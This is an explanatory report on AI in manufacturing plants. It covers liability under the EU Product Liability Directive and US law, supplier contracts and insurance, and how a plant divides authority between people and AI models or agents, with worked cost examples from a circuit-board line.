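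Retraining is harder to fit within the draft's rules. Merck's model for semiconductor chemicals stayed accurate only when it was updated roughly every ten days, or about 36 times a year. The draft allows updates between periods of use, but each would require a documented decision on testing, and often a new test. Reusing the same test data 36 times would also gradually make the data less independent. For a process that changes this quickly, a plant could approve the retraining procedure once and set limits on how far each new version may differ. The quality manager would then examine only the versions that exceed those limits, though the draft does not provide for this arrangement.

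Several of the requirements take little work by comparison. Any plant can write down what a model is for, measure how well its inspectors perform before replacing them, and keep a set of test parts away from the supplier. A few days' production on the circuit-board line contains enough defective boards for a first test, though not enough with rare defects. That much work is justified when each error costs €500, but probably not for a model that only sets the order in which vehicles collect pallets.

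The quality unit's veto is harder for other industries to copy. In a drug plant, a production manager who ships a batch the unit has rejected breaks the law. Elsewhere, the quality manager's power to reject a model or stop its use usually depends on company rules and customer contracts.

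## Who pays when an AI-informed decision causes harm?

Who pays depends largely on who was harmed and what they lost. A company may have to pay for an accident even if it followed every safety rule, and it may owe nothing for a careless mistake if the law gives nobody a claim against it.

Suppose three things go wrong. A robot's machine-learning vision system fails to detect a worker carrying a large box, and the robot breaks the worker's arm. A circuit board with a cracked joint passes inspection, goes into a fan heater and starts a fire in a customer's flat. A faulty update to the inspection model lets bad boards through for a month, and the plant owner has to scrap or replace them. The rules vary by country, but payment usually works roughly as follows.

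| Harm | Who can claim, and from whom | What they must show | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | The worker, from accident insurance and then from the machine builder, integrator or AI supplier | For insurance, an injury at work; for a lawsuit, usually a defect that caused it | The accident insurer, which may recover money from the companies that made the equipment |
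| Injured customer | The customer, from the makers of the product and of the faulty part | A defect that caused the harm | Those makers and their insurers |
| Scrapped boards or an idle line | The plant owner, from the AI supplier or integrator | A broken promise in the contract, and the resulting loss | The plant owner, for anything above the contract's limits |

### Software becomes a product

In *Liability for defective products* (2024), the European Parliament and Council of the EU rewrote the rules for the first two cases. This law, the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers software, including AI, whether it runs on the machine or in the cloud, so an AI supplier counts as a manufacturer.

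The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. Most of the AI now running in factories will therefore remain under the old rules unless someone changes it substantially.

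The directive does not count information as a product, so it does not cover an e-book that gives a wrong oven temperature. A language-model assistant that gives a technician the same wrong temperature is harder to classify, because the assistant is software but its answer is information. Courts will have to decide which matters more.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after sale and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The robot's builder can't escape liability just by warning that the camera may overlook people with boxes. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by people who work with machinery. If a safety camera misses even one person, that is strong evidence that it is defective, but a court could still decide that the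 public wasn't entitled to expect a camera that never fails.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The injured worker can claim from the robot's builder, and also from the AI supplier if a defect in the supplier's model made the robot defective. Each owes the full amount, and they divide it between themselves afterwards. The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the builder's instructions, such as an instruction to make the camera less sensitive. If the builder used a free open-source model that its developers released outside any business, only the builder is liable.

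Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after sale. But a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply software updates, and while it has that control it is liable for harm caused by a bad update or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A safety camera whose model gets worse as the lighting changes could fall under this rule. The manufacturer has a defence if it supplied the update and the plant owner didn't install it.

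A plant owner can also count as the manufacturer. Speeding up a robot so much that it needs new safety controls is a substantial modification under machinery law. An owner who does this is liable for the modified robot unless they prove that the harm came from a part the change did not affect. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not settle how this liability fits with national rules that protect employers from lawsuits by their own staff.

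Having a person approve the AI's output gives a manufacturer little protection. Suppose a defective model recommends a dangerous setting, a technician approves it and a colleague gets hurt. The manufacturer still owes the colleague full compensation, because another person's mistake does not reduce its liability. But if the technician is hurt instead, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the technician's own fault.

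### Proving what the model did

An injured worker has no access to the camera's AI model or its test results. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets.

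The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A machine that cannot record the data the law requires breaks such a rule.

In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

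The worker may still find that the evidence is gone. People have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, but machinery law requires companies to keep data about a learning system's safety decisions for only one year. A worker who first consults a lawyer after 18 months might learn that the plant has legally deleted the recording. If the plant owner holds the data but the worker is suing only the builder, the directive's disclosure rule does not apply to the plant owner, and the worker depends on national rules for getting evidence from third parties.

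### The customer with the burnt flat

The customer has an easier case than the worker. The customer has to show only that the heater was defective and caused the fire, and needs no evidence about how anyone inspected the board. The heater's maker is liable, and so is the company that made the board, because the board is a component. Neither can avoid liability by proving that it inspected the board carefully.

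The AI supplier is harder to hold liable because its inspection software is not part of the heater. The customer would have to prove that the software was a defective product and that the defect caused the fire. This might be possible, but the customer has little reason to try when two other companies already owe the full amount. In practice, the heater's maker or its insurer pays and then claims from the board maker, which has to rely on its contract with the AI supplier to recover any money.

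The customer can claim for injuries and for the contents of the flat, but not for the heater itself. If the heater had burned down a workshop, the directive would not have covered tools used only for work, even those of a self-employed person. Companies cannot claim under the directive unless they take over an injured person's claim, as an insurer may do after paying that person.

### Which countries are ready

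EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. Other countries may also have finished since the summer.

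If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. So for a while, lawsuits over the same faulty camera could end differently in Munich and Madrid.

Some differences between countries will last longer. The directive lets manufacturers defend themselves by proving that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter for learned models, which sometimes fail in ways nobody had seen before. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden also plan less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, which might conflict with the directive.

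### The proposal that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive covers defective products, so it offers little help when a company uses a sound product badly. In the earlier example, a plant owner stopped inspecting its crane because a model's forecasts looked good. If the brake fails and the load injures a visiting lorry driver, the crane and the software may both have worked as their makers promised. The driver would have to sue the plant owner under national law and prove that the owner was careless and that this caused the accident.

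In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped with such claims. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A 2024 revision would also have placed more responsibility on companies that use AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The driver would still have had to establish the plant owner's fault.

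The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. One of the European Parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

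Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is weak for factories, because the AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation and most production AI falls outside its high-risk duties. A better argument against reviving the proposal is that the Product Liability Directive already covers many of the injuries people worry about, so a second law would matter mainly in cases like the crane.

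### Why American workers sue equipment makers

In nearly every US state, employers must have workers' compensation insurance, which pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages, no matter who was at fault. In return, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions such as deliberate injury.

Workers' compensation insurance pays nothing for pain and suffering. To recover that and the rest of the wages, the worker with the broken arm has to sue someone other than the employer, most obviously the companies that built the robot, wrote its software or installed the line. Those companies may face a lawsuit even if the employer made the worst mistake. If the worker wins, the compensation insurer can usually reclaim what it has paid.

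In some states the defendants can still blame the employer. In 2012, a chiller made by Trane tipped over and paralysed Kyle Davis while he was installing it. In its *Memorandum and Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion to Strike Nonparty Fault*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let Trane argue that someone outside the lawsuit was also at fault. Michigan juries divide fault into percentages, and a defendant normally pays only its own share.

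Suppose a Michigan jury sets the damages for the broken arm at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the employer and 40% to the robot's builder. The builder pays $400,000. The worker can't collect the other $600,000 from the employer, and the insurance benefits may cover only a small part of it. Under the EU directive, a liable builder would owe the worker the full $1 million and would have to seek any contribution from others.

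### *Holbrook v. Prodomax*

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died at a Michigan car-parts plant on 7 July 2015. According to the lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, Holbrook was working in one section of a trailer-hitch line when a robot from another section entered it. The robot was moving a hitch toward a fixture that already held one, and crushed Holbrook's head between the two hitches.

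A safety investigation found that the plant was not using lockout, the practice of shutting off a machine and locking the switch before anyone goes inside. The employer, Ventra, was fined $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*.

Holbrook's husband sued five other companies in 2017: FANUC, Nachi, Lincoln Electric, Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax. Flex-N-Gate was the employer's parent company, and Prodomax had designed, built and installed the line, as the lawyer Alexander explains. The law firm Beasley Allen lists the claims as design and manufacturing defects, failure to warn, negligence and breach of an implied warranty (an unwritten promise that a product is fit for use).

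The court dismissed one robot maker in August 2019. An engineer from that company had inspected the plant and stated under oath that none of the company's robots were near the accident, according to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019). Flex-N-Gate left the case in September 2021 because state law blocked the negligence claims against it, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

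The US District Court for the Western District of Michigan treated software as a product in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), which decided two motions by Prodomax. The law firm Faegre Drinker cautions in *Software Liability* (2022) that this may be an outlier, since most US courts that had considered the question found that software is not a product. It is less clear how the claims against Prodomax ended, so the case can't show what an integrator has to pay for a death like this.

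The case involved industrial robots, not AI, but a fatal accident with a learned system would probably lead to a similar list of defendants. A company would find it harder to show that its product was not involved. An engineer can see whose robots stood near the victim, but investigators would need records from the camera's model, the robot's controls and the integrator's software to find out which of them failed.

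Proving a defective design would also be different for a camera that uses a learned model than for a conventional robot. Michigan law generally requires the claimant to show that a practical, safer alternative existed when the product left the manufacturer. An expert might point to a missing barrier between two sections of a conventional robot, but for the camera might have to find or train a better model and test both models on the same images. This is possible but expensive, and it requires a copy of the original model, which the supplier may have replaced several times since the accident.

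### When only the plant loses money

Product liability law offers little help to the plant owner with a month of defective boards. The EU directive excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable for injuries but not for lost money.

American courts often make a similar distinction. In 2023, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against HDI Global, an insurer that had sued a maker of magnesium parts. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *HDI Global SE v. Magnesium Prods. of Am., Inc* (2023), the court held that the general duty of care does not extend to "intangible economic losses". A plant owner with an idle production line therefore depends mostly on its contracts to recover such losses.

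The supplier's warranty, its promise about the product, may cover less than the plant owner thinks. Software suppliers often promise only that the product will work as its documentation describes. If neither the contract nor the documentation gives a detection rate, the supplier may not have broken any promise when a model's rate drops from 93% to 60%.

Even when the supplier is liable, a cap in the contract can limit what it pays. Many software contracts set the cap at one year's fees. Suppose the plant owner pays €60,000 a year, and a faulty update cuts the share of defective boards caught from 93% to 60%. Another 33 defective boards get through each day, at a cost of €500 each, or €16,500 a day. After 30 days the loss is €495,000. The supplier pays at most €60,000, and the plant owner bears the other €435,000, although the supplier caused all of it. If the contract also excludes lost profits,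 the plant owner may get nothing for the time the line stood idle.

Suppliers have a good reason to insist on caps. If this supplier sent the same update to 200 similar plants, the total loss could reach €99 million, against yearly fees of €12 million. Without a cap, it would have to charge far more or risk bankruptcy, and a bankrupt supplier can't compensate anyone. But the supplier could also have tested the update more easily than anyone else, and its liability reaches the cap on the fourth day, after which it owes nothing more however long the fault continues.

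A plant owner with some bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for losses caused by updates, or for the right to keep the old version until the plant has tested the new one on its own boards. Small plants that buy a standard product on standard terms will probably get neither.

Courts enforce most liability caps between companies, but generally not to protect a supplier that committed fraud. Fraud is harder to prove than a broken promise because the buyer has to show deception. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp* (2026), a dispute in which AI was not the central issue, an integrator accused a robot maker of fraud over machinery for an automation project. A US District Court let part of the case continue.

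Companies also use indemnities, which are promises to reimburse each other. An AI supplier might agree to cover the board maker's costs if a customer sues over a missed crack. The promise is worth little if it falls under the same €60,000 cap.

The EU directive lets a machine builder waive its right to recover compensation it pays to an injured person from a small software supplier. The waiver must be in their contract, and the supplier must have fewer than 50 employees and meet a limit on its finances. The injured person can still sue the supplier directly, since no contract can limit that right.

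### What insurance leaves out

A plant owner's liability policy typically pays when the plant injures other people or damages their property. It does not usually pay for the plant's own scrap. Insurance for lost production often requires physical damage, such as a fire, so it may not cover a line that stood idle because a model rejected every board.

Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These would not normally affect a claim over a camera model that sorts boards, but they could affect one over a machine setting that a language model proposed. Broader exclusions might apply to both. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies against the new EU rules, including any exclusions and any indemnities they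 have promised to others.

The plant owner cannot recover the remaining €435,000 through the AI supplier's insurance, even if the supplier is insured for financial losses that its software causes to customers. The insurer pays only what the supplier legally owes, and the contract limits that to €60,000.

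## How can a plant match authority to responsibility?

Authority matches responsibility when the person who must answer for a decision can also change it. The plant owner has good reason to settle in advance who may make which decisions, because the owner usually bears most of the loss when a wrong decision costs money but injures nobody.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people who oversee AI need the right information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to step in, and a way to do so that works in the time available. Without these, they are responsible but have no real power to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to a factory.

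### Four questions about each decision

For each decision, a plant can ask how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, and whether a person has information the model lacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, uses similar criteria and treats reversibility as the most important, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

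The answers point to one of four arrangements:

- Automatic action suits errors that are cheap and easy to undo. If a decision must come faster than a person can review it, the plant has to automate it or keep AI out of it.
- Advice suits decisions where a person knows things the model doesn't and has time to use them. The person may choose something the model never proposed.
- Approval before action suits serious errors, if the person can compare the proposal with other evidence.
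- A second independent check suits the few decisions that could do the most damage.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | What a person may know | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pallet a vehicle collects first | Short delay | Yes | Seconds | Little | Automatic |
| Move a flagged board to the reject bin | €5 | Yes, until someone scraps it | Seconds | Little | Automatic |
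| Lower the oven temperature by five degrees | Scrap and missed defects | The setting, but not the boards already made | Minutes | A new alloy or a recent repair | Approval |
| Replace a gearbox early | Needless repair | No | Days | Noise, heat, oil samples | Advice |
| Install a new model version | More missed defects every day | The version, but not the boards already shipped | Weeks | New products, customers' needs | Approval and a second check |
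| Stop a robot when a person comes near | Injury | No | Fractions of a second | Nothing in time | Automatic, preferably with fixed rules |

Reversing a change doesn't undo its effect on boards already made. An engineer can restore the oven's old temperature at once, but the line makes about seven boards a minute. If a test reveals the mistake after half an hour, about 200 boards have already gone through at the wrong temperature.

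### What ExxonMobil lets its agents do

A plant doesn't have to give a capable model more authority. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. At the second level of permission, an agent only advises. At the third it acts under supervision, and at the fourth it pursues a goal within fixed limits without approval for each step. The company expects most of its agents to stay at the first three levels.

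Zheng and colleagues document two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed with less autonomy than their rated ability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could do the whole job from a single instruction, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The repairs are reversible, and staff can check the results against known data.

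The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Its findings are also hard for a reviewer to verify independently. Zheng and colleagues argue that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before it does harm, but they report no figures on how often reviewers do. Limiting an agent to advice prevents it from acting on its own mistakes, but the engineer still needs other evidence to check that advice.

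### Why a signature can add so little

Suppose a supervisor has to sign off on each board that the model marks for rejection, and sees only the board's score. A correctly set threshold already gives the cheaper action for every score, so overruling it costs money on average. A supervisor who knows that the threshold is wrong would do better to correct it once for all boards.

The signer can improve on the score only with other evidence, such as the board itself or a measurement, and time to examine it. If an agent sent a technician 240 requests in an eight-hour shift, one every two minutes, and a proper check took five minutes, the technician would need 20 hours to check them all. Sending only the 40 riskiest requests would reduce that to three hours and 20 minutes.

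In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills it requires. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, so the effect in factories could be larger or smaller.

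*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. People can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which prevents them from anchoring on it. They can give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Managers can limit the workload and audit a sample of agreements. These steps would take too long for thousands of boards a day, but they are practical for a new threshold or an expensive repair.

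### When a second check is independent

If one inspector finds 70% of defects and a second, equally good inspector checks independently, together they should find 91%, because both would miss only 9% (30% of 30%). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether people put in the same effort when they know someone else is also checking.

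Cymek ran two experiments with simulated mammograms. In each, about 20 people searched alone for rare targets and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. In the first experiment, the second person could not see what the first had marked. Nobody appeared to slack, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but still found about as many targets as the first and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs again did better than people working alone. So seeing the first result did not make the second check useless, at least in this task. But in an earlier study of simulated chemical production, which Cymek also describes, people who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects.

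When a plant gets a second opinion, it should hide the first result from the second inspector. The same picture can still fool both people, so an electrical test, which measures something different, is more likely to catch what the first inspector missed.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published their guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They wrote it for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but much of it applies to any plant with similar equipment. Besides the limits for returning to a system without AI, they recommend that owners:

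- define the roles of data owners, model developers and users, partly to avoid confusion after an incident
- log the AI's actions under an identity that differs from those of people and machines
- require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately
- agree with suppliers on when the plant can switch AI features off, and keep control of the switch

The supplier notice could be especially valuable because a supplier hears about problems at many plants. If one customer discovers that the model misses cracked joints, the others need to know within days. A contract could specify what triggers a notice, such as any confirmed fall in the detection rate for a product that several customers make.

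Switching the model off also requires people who can take over its work. If the circuit-board plant has kept just one inspector, who has time to check only the flagged boards, it will have to slow the line, bring in trained staff or keep using a model it no longer trusts.

The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This is hard to dispute as a statement about accountability, but it does not specify which humans. An operator cannot stop a robot in a fraction of a second, and people who watch a reliable system for hours become worse at noticing its failures. The statement makes more sense if "humans" includes the engineers who design the safety limits and the managers who decide how the plant uses them. The agencies do mention people who build tools for oversight and safety.

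The agencies also acknowledge that operators may rely on AI too much and lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest that staff learn to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration readings or their own senses. This fits the evidence that people help most when they have information the model lacks. The agencies' claim that keeping a human in the loop benefits safety and reliability is less convincing, because they give no evidence of how often that person catches an error.

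The guidance is voluntary, but a plant owner can make parts of it binding on a supplier by including them in the contract.

### A fictional generator

CISA and its partners give the example of an invented company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them.

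The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could cost far more, especially if the company has cut its inspections because of the forecasts.

The targets would also take years to test. Suppose the generator fails once in five years on average, and the model catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy months. Over five years, the company should expect about three false alarms and at most one real one. It could meet its cost target in the first year by ignoring every alarm, without learning anything about the model.

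Thirty days' warning gives a person plenty of time to gather evidence, so the method above suggests limiting the model to advice. The model raises an alarm, a technician measures vibration or takes an oil sample, and a manager decides. Routine inspections should continue until the company has better evidence than one year without problems.

The example names an operations team that schedules maintenance, technicians who do it and equipment owners who bear the costs, but not who decides when they disagree. Automation World's *Industrial AI's Next Challenge Is Deciding Who Makes The Decision?* (2026) describes such a dispute. AI predicts that a critical machine will fail, and maintenance wants to shut it down. Production has orders to fill, the spare parts are three days away and finance wants the cheaper option. An agent could weigh all this and recommend an answer, but someone would still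 have to decide. That should be a person who answers for both the repair budget and the lost orders, often the plant manager, because anyone else will tend to count only one side's costs.

### Who decides what on the circuit-board line

The table below is one way to divide the authority on the circuit-board line. Another plant might choose different job titles.

| Task or decision | Who has the authority | What that person needs |
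|---|---|---|
| Own the labels | Quality manager | Agreement studies and retests of disputed boards |
| Set the threshold | Process engineer proposes, quality manager approves | The cost of scrap and of customers' losses |
| Approve model changes | Quality manager | A test on boards the AI supplier has never had |
| Watch for drift | Process engineer | Daily charts and the results of random checks |
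| Override the model on one board | Inspector | Time, tools to examine the board and a place to record the reason |
| Stop the line | Any operator | A stop button and no need to ask permission |
| Switch the model off | Shift supervisor | Written limits and enough trained inspectors |
| Review missed defects | A quality engineer who did not set the threshold | Test results, customer returns and the decision log |

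The plant manager is responsible for making sure these people have the time and staff to do their jobs. The AI supplier can build a new model version but should not be able to install it alone.

Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that the people who run production should set such thresholds, because suppliers and IT departments don't know what an error costs on a particular line. Panigrahi co-founded an industrial software company, but this argument favours the manufacturers who buy such software. Its weakness is that production managers may count scrap and lost output more carefully than losses to the plant's customers, so the quality manager approves the threshold here, much as the quality unit approves specifications in drug manufacturing.

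Anyone may stop the line, but restarting it should need the shift supervisor's agreement. A needless stop loses a few minutes of production, while a line restarted with an unsolved fault can produce bad boards for hours.

In a plant with one quality manager, that person may have to fill several of these roles. Someone else should still review missed defects, even if it's a manager from another department. Otherwise, the quality manager will be investigating a threshold they approved.

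Some problems can't be seen by looking at one board at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight for patterns that emerge over days or weeks. On this line, the inspector handles real-time oversight and the process engineer handles systemic oversight. The inspector needs an easy way to tell the engineer that, for instance, the model has been rejecting dull joints all morning.

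### Reconstructing one bad decision

Suppose a board with a cracked joint fails at a customer's site eight months after it left the plant. To find out what happened, an investigator needs these records:

- the board's serial number, its image and the oven readings, with the clock that supplied each time stamp
- the model version, the score and the threshold in force at that moment
- what the inspector's screen showed, including any heatmap
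- who or what acted, when the request appeared, when the answer came and any reason given
- the speed of the line and the number of boards waiting
- the results of later tests and repairs

If the plant keeps a record of only the inspector's approval, only the inspector will appear responsible. A fuller record might show that the threshold was too high and that the inspector cleared the board in a random check with 40 more waiting.

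CISA and its partners recommend giving AI a separate identity. Without one, if an agent changes an oven setting through a technician's account, the log will show that the technician changed it. Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's data-repair system passes the user's identity through each agent to the tool that finally acts, and that nobody can alter the record.

Storage should rarely be an obstacle. If each image takes up two megabytes, a day's boards need 20 gigabytes and a year's boards need about seven terabytes. However, the plant has to stop the data historian from compressing readings it may need as evidence.

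Detailed logs can also harm the people they record. A manager could use the response times to rank inspectors by speed, which would give them a reason to click faster. The plant can limit this by allowing access to the logs only for investigations and agreeing on the rules with the workers beforehand.

### What people are rewarded for

An operator with formal authority to stop the line may never use it if their bonus depends on output. A ten-minute stop means about 70 fewer boards. If the plant earns €20 on each, it loses about €1,400, less than the cost of three missed defects at €500 each. But the lost boards appear in the operator's figures that day, while the cost of missed defects appears in another department's budget months later. One remedy is to leave good-faith stops out of the output target, even those that prove unnecessary.

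Reviews can distort decisions in the same way. Suppose an inspector believes that a board the model has passed has a 30% chance of being defective. On average, rejecting it costs the plant €3.50 and passing it costs €150. But if the supervisor reviews only overrides, agreeing with the model is the safest choice for the inspector, who would have to explain an unnecessary rejection seven times out of ten but would not be asked about a board that passed.

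The supervisor can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of cases where the inspector agreed with the AI, and by judging each decision on what the inspector could have known at the time. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

A manager who justified buying the model by promising to save inspectors' hours also has an incentive to cut the daily random check of 200 passed boards, because that would save more hours. But the check provides the evidence that would show if the model got worse. Someone who isn't paid from that manager's budget should therefore have to approve any reduction in the check.

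### Asking the workers before the purchase

Holmes argues that operators, maintenance managers and team leads should help shape an AI project before the company decides what to buy. They know where information is missing and which decisions require experience. On the circuit-board line, the inspectors could point out that some dull joints are sound, or that they need to tilt a board to see a crack.

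The plant has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can still ask for a different screen, a field for override reasons, access to logs or a switch to turn the model off. It can also run the model for a few weeks without showing anyone its output, then let the inspectors examine the boards on which they and the model disagreed.

The review *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a study of manufacturing workplaces that use AI. In that study, workers' sense that they could influence decisions involving AI was the strongest predictor of their wellbeing and of whether they stayed engaged with the tools. This finding does not show that influence improved their wellbeing or reduced defects.

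Inspectors who expect to lose their jobs may exaggerate a model's faults, just as a supplier may play them down. The plant can settle many disputes about these faults by testing the model on boards whose condition is already known.

### Should plant agents act without approval?

In 2026 much of the debate about plant AI has been about agents that carry out several steps themselves. Panigrahi writes that such systems already detect a worn bearing, order the part and rearrange the production schedule without operator input, but names no plant where this happens. An article in Fortune (2025) about Bosch's industrial software business describes scheduling agents that can move workers between shifts in real time.

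TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* is more cautious, reporting that agents mostly coordinate work and that their use in production remains limited. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and rated each company's use on a six-level scale. Production use stayed at the first three levels, partly because the companies had no accepted way to qualify an agent for a higher one. The study covers software engineering, so it is only indirect evidence about machinery.

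Panigrahi argues that agents should take some actions without approval, because operators who must approve every reorder and schedule change start to do so by reflex, which delays work without protecting the plant. Panigrahi instead proposes three zones. The agent handles familiar, low-risk actions alone, pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk is moderate, and waits for a full review when the risk is high or the situation is new. The middle zone is the least convincing, since quick confirmations tend to become reflexive.

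Supporters of human approval point out that a bad action in a plant has physical consequences. Industry Today's *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* argues that a person should approve any action that affects operations, safety or data integrity, and that generative AI should not control equipment at all. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* reports that the software supplier HighByte has worked on this question with customers at Bayer and Alcon, and that for now the AI assists the people who make the decisions.

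The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), the Honeywell executive Russ Ford argues for agents that act, but would keep people in the loop for safety-critical decisions, emergencies and unfamiliar situations. Ford would also restrict every action with fixed engineering rules. Honeywell sells such systems, so its claims about their benefits need independent evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about routine changes with moderate consequences, such as correcting an oven.

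That disagreement depends on how the cost of waiting for approval compares with the cost of an unnoticed mistake. For a rough calculation, suppose the oven drifts and the share of defective boards rises from 1% to 5%. If a technician takes 20 minutes to approve the agent's correction, the extra missed defects cost about €200. Suppose instead that the agent acts alone and makes a wrong change to a healthy oven, which causes the same rise in defects. If nobody notices for eight hours, the extra missed defects cost about €4,700.

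If the technician would have caught every wrong change, letting the agent act alone is cheaper only if fewer than about 4% of its changes are wrong. That limit rises to about 50% if a test on the next boards reveals a bad change and software reverses it within 20 minutes. It also rises if the technician would have approved most of the wrong changes. For decisions like this one, a plant may gain more from faster detection and automatic reversal than from requiring another approval.

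The plant must limit both how fast the agent can change a setting and how far it can move it in total. An agent that may change the oven temperature by two degrees an hour could otherwise move it 16 degrees in an eight-hour shift without breaking its rule. Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce both limits, and only the process engineer and the quality manager, acting together, should be able to change them.
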